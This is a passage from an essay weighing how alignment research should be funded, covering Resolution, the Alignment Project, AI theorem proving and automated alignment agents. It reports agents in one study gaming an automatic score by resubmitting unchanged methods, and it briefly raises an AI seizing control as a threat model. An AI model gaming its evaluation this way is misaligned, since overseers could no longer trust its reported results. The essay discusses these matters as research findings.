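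It is less certain whether his work answers the feedback claim. Murfet said on AXRP that people had been right a year earlier to wonder whether the theory was only a fascinating distraction, but that experiments since then had made it much less speculative. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, Timaeus has used its methods to find important changes during the training of models with up to 7 billion parameters. But Resolution's founders, including Murfet, say that no existing theory non-profit has affected how deep learning works at the largest scale, so a sceptic could reasonably say that the most important test is still to come.

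Timaeus has tried to make it easier for specialists from other fields to enter alignment research. It planned to bring scientists in through concrete projects and to pilot a graduate course at Melbourne on mathematical methods in AI safety.

### One organisation or many grants

Resolution's founders have a different objection to open calls, which applies even if every grantee is talented. They think researchers in separate organisations meet too rarely. If groups share ideas every six months and very capable AI is three years away, they have six chances to learn from each other, while colleagues who talk every week have more than 150.

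The founders expect the best results to come from combining fields. A game theorist might prove that two debaters can settle into a stable pattern of honest behaviour, but the proof is useless if training never leads them to that pattern. The game theorist may not know enough about training to see this, while a specialist in learning theory could spot it in a casual conversation. Similarly, Timaeus's work might show when in training a developer should intervene, while research on scalable oversight shows what behaviour to aim for. Grantees spread across eight countries might discover such connections only after publishing.

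The founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. Part of the money would pay for automated research. They also think a large organisation could afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models. To preserve some variety, several research directors would choose their own topics and hire their own teams, and all would report to Irving.

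Researchers who share an employer are more likely to make the same mistakes. The founders criticise AI companies for narrowing their safety research to too few different bets, and admit that their own organisation could narrow in the same way. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that no single bet within alignment is very likely to work. Sixty unconnected grants protect against a shared mistake better than one office in Berkeley, even if each team learns more slowly.

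A funder can also get people to meet without employing them. ARIA expected its theorists to gather every quarter, and monthly meetings of grantees working on related questions would cost little compared with an average grant of £450,000. These meetings would still be less useful than a shared office, but grantees would have 36 exchanges over a three-year programme instead of six.

The larger difficulty is where Resolution's researchers will come from. Its founders acknowledge that competing for experienced people may worsen the shortage of them. They do not plan to hire early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring, which they say could unintentionally reduce opportunities for that group. They would like somebody to create posts similar to postdoctoral fellowships for younger researchers with their own ideas, and they may one day pass on grants to smaller organisations.

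An established mathematician who already has a promising approach to alignment might do well at Resolution. But in 2022, Murfet doubted that his mathematics had anything to do with alignment, so he would have needed someone to keep writing to him first.

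## Does recruiting mathematicians still make sense when AI systems prove theorems?

In June 2026, four months after UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's grants, several people who had run the project announced the non-profit now called Resolution. They had spent the previous year persuading mathematicians to work on alignment, and now hoped AI systems would do much of the mathematics. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that his team at UK AISI had made a "bet on field building", and that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines".

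Irving said he left government for family reasons. His partner was better off back in the United States, and he can do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. So his departure is not a sign that he thought the call had failed, and he still thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments. Resolution's spending plans are better evidence of what he now thinks alignment needs.

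Coefficient Giving has since granted Resolution $160 million. At recent exchange rates, that is more than four times the £27 million behind the Alignment Project's first round. The base grant is $108 million, a small part of which will go to alignment researchers elsewhere. The other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project took more than six months from opening to announcing its awards.

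### Why theory might be easier to automate

Irving argues that developers can train a model very effectively on tasks a computer can mark, because nobody has to judge each attempt. Writing a proof in Lean is one such task, since the checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of the surrounding prose. Experiments are harder to mark because somebody has to decide whether a result shows what it seems to show. Irving expects models to become good at less checkable work too, but he says they are better at checkable work.

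If he is right, AI could speed up alignment theory more than alignment experiments, and a funder might get more theorems by paying for computing than for salaries. The founders of Resolution also want to use theory to decide which automated experiments are worth running, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They plan to check theory and experiments against each other to find mistakes in both.

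The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about experiments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that much experimental alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He and Irving have different kinds of checking in mind. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem describes real AI systems, while an experiment at least involves real systems.

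### What AI systems have proved

Companies' claims about AI mathematics have not always held up. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the maintainer of a list of Erdős problems had missed. But in May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Resolution's founders cited this disproof as a sign that automated theory was becoming possible.

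Since September, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have announced full or partial solutions to three of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. All three solutions have proofs in Lean, but outsiders have confirmed different things about each.

The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

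The second was the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to give a rigorous foundation to equations that particle physicists already use. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem, and said in November that they were satisfied. Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that they also said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

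The third was the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. The non-profit that develops the language ran the proof through its checker and reported "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

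Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. A checker confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. In the week after the announcement, nobody outside the team had reported checking this, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

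OpenAI's largest set of results is also its least certain. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

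The warning proved justified a day later, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and thought seven were relevant, and that only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

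One of the results with a Lean proof is the Unique Games Conjecture, from complexity theory, a field from which the Alignment Project particularly wanted to attract researchers. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is as hard as any problem in NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

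These well-known results suggest that Irving's first step is sound, although none of them is about alignment. AI systems can now prove difficult theorems in the fields that alignment theory draws on, and a computer has checked every step of the best proofs.

AI systems also prove theorems cheaply. In August, OpenAI published ten results and estimated that the computing needed to find the solutions would cost customers about $2,000 in total, or $200 per result, as Zvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, though people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit.

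The October figures include failed attempts. If all 4,000 attempts took three hours each, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours of computing, or 32 for each of the 372 families. That would still cost far less than an average Alignment Project grant. However, OpenAI had not released the model that produced the October results, so a university team could not have bought the same performance.

### AI agents that do alignment research

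Anthropic has tested automating a different kind of research, experimental work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small language models, including sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model with it for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests and sent the results to the agent.

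The program measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed on each test, then took the geometric mean across the tests. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by ignoring a test. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

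Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. These people had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long at $4 an hour each would cost about $130, not counting the hardware for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

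This comparison heavily favours the agents. The people submitted a single idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high by luck. If each score had a random error of about two points, the best of 150 equally good methods would seem about five points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

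Thirty runs that started with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the human ideas came from people already in the field, and the agents had read the same literature, so this result may not mean that agents don't need human guidance. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published approach. Outsiders might add more variety. A funder could test this cheaply by collecting ideas from, say, statisticians and economists and giving them to the agents.

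The study weakens Irving's contrast between theory and experiment, because its experiments were also easy to automate. Like proofs, they can be scored quickly and automatically. Chen and colleagues chose the faults partly for that reason, and they name scalable oversight as an example of work that is harder to supervise. So the study did not cover scalable oversight, which is the problem the Alignment Project asked complexity theorists to work on.

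Even with an automatic score, some agents cheated. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

### Choosing what to prove

A valid proof can be useless if the definitions are wrong. Suppose a model proves that an oversight scheme never rewards a false answer. Lean, a proof checker, would accept the proof even if the scheme never rewarded any answer. A person would notice the problem at once in this example, but the same mistake could be very hard to see in a definition hundreds of lines long.

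Other theorems have sensible definitions but make an assumption that fails in practice. Suppose nine judges vote on an answer, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong only about 2% of the time if the judges err independently, but 20% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. An AI system could probably prove both the theorems that Ines, the invented sensor theorist, had planned and a version for shared errors. But someone first has to know that human judges share errors and ask for that version.

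Resolution's founders largely accept this. They write that AI systems do not yet have the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove. The founders are also not confident that automation will work in time. They plan to hire people with that judgement and have AI systems do more of the remaining work.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues give a stronger warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), arguing that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. Much alignment research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success, where people may miss the agents' mistakes. If an assessment depends on 20 judgements from such tasks, each independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 36%. Irving and Jacob Pfau co-wrote the paper, so they are pursuing automation at Resolution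 with its dangers in mind.

Checking can sometimes be dangerous, as a member of UK AISI's alignment team argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. For example, the only conclusive way to test whether a powerful AI system would seize control if it could is to give it the opportunity, so developers can't train a model on thousands of attempts to answer that question.

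However, people may lose their advantage in choosing questions. Several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release, because they thought these were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have thought of. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. But a model that can pose a good question in pure mathematics may not be able to identify which questions matter for alignment, because that depends on how developers build and use AI systems.

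### Whom to recruit, and how soon

If AI systems prove theorems cheaply, funders gain less from recruiting people whose main strength is proving theorems that others have stated. For example, UK AISI has asked whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate needs exponential time. A funder could spend a few thousand pounds trying current models on this question before offering anyone a two-year grant to answer it. Otherwise, the grant might produce a proof only months before a model would have found it, even if the mathematician would never have worked on the question without the grant.

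A call could instead look for people who are good at choosing definitions. The Alignment Project's form could have asked applicants to describe a definition or conjecture they introduced that others went on to use. ARIA asked its theorists to state problems precisely enough to formalize in Lean. An entrant who can do that for an alignment problem gives other researchers a precise statement they can try to prove with an AI model. People who know Lean well could also check that formal statements match what researchers intend.

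Automated proof matters less for some of the other disciplines in the call. Cognitive scientists will still need to run experiments with people to learn how often human judges make the same errors, because no one can prove that from theorems alone. Their measurements may even become more valuable, because researchers can use them to tell which of the many available theorems apply.

Some theorists may now want to change fields anyway. In September, Dor Minzer of MIT, who had worked on problems related to the Unique Games Conjecture for seven years, heard a rumour that OpenAI was about to publish a proof of it. Within three days he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper, unpolished but mathematically complete, proving a weaker result. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) suggests that the fear of being overtaken will leave young researchers with fewer topics to choose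 from. Daniel Murfet gave a similar reason for leaving pure mathematics. If many others feel the same way, calls will attract mathematicians more easily, but more of those mathematicians would have come without a grant.

Mathematicians may also become less willing to describe their ideas in proposals. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising directions. An alignment funder would welcome an early solution from a company, but the applicant might lose the credit. The funder could reduce this fear by keeping proposals confidential and by continuing a grant even if an AI system solves the problem first, so that the grantee can work out what the solution means for real systems.

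How soon a grant must produce results depends on when AI might overtake human researchers. Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will most likely arrive within two to three years, though he accepts it could take ten. On his main forecast, someone who started a two-year grant now and spent the first year learning about alignment would have little more than a year to contribute.

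Suppose a funder can spend the same sum on an entrant or on computing for people already in the field. The entrant spends a year learning and then produces one useful result a year, with a 50% chance of staying in alignment after a two-year grant. The computing produces two useful results straight away. If human research stops mattering after two years, the entrant produces one result. If it matters for ten, the entrant produces five on average. The entrant is the better choice unless the funder thinks the two-year timeline is at least 75% likely. Including the cost of employing the entrant after the grant would lower that threshold.

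Funders can wait for better models before buying computing, but they can't delay training people in the same way, because judgement takes years to develop. So even a funder who expects machines to do most of the work has a reason to recruit early. The funder could limit the risk by asking each entrant to produce, within the first few months, a precisely stated question and an explanation of why the answer matters. Other researchers could then work on that question, with or without AI, even if the entrant went back to their old field.
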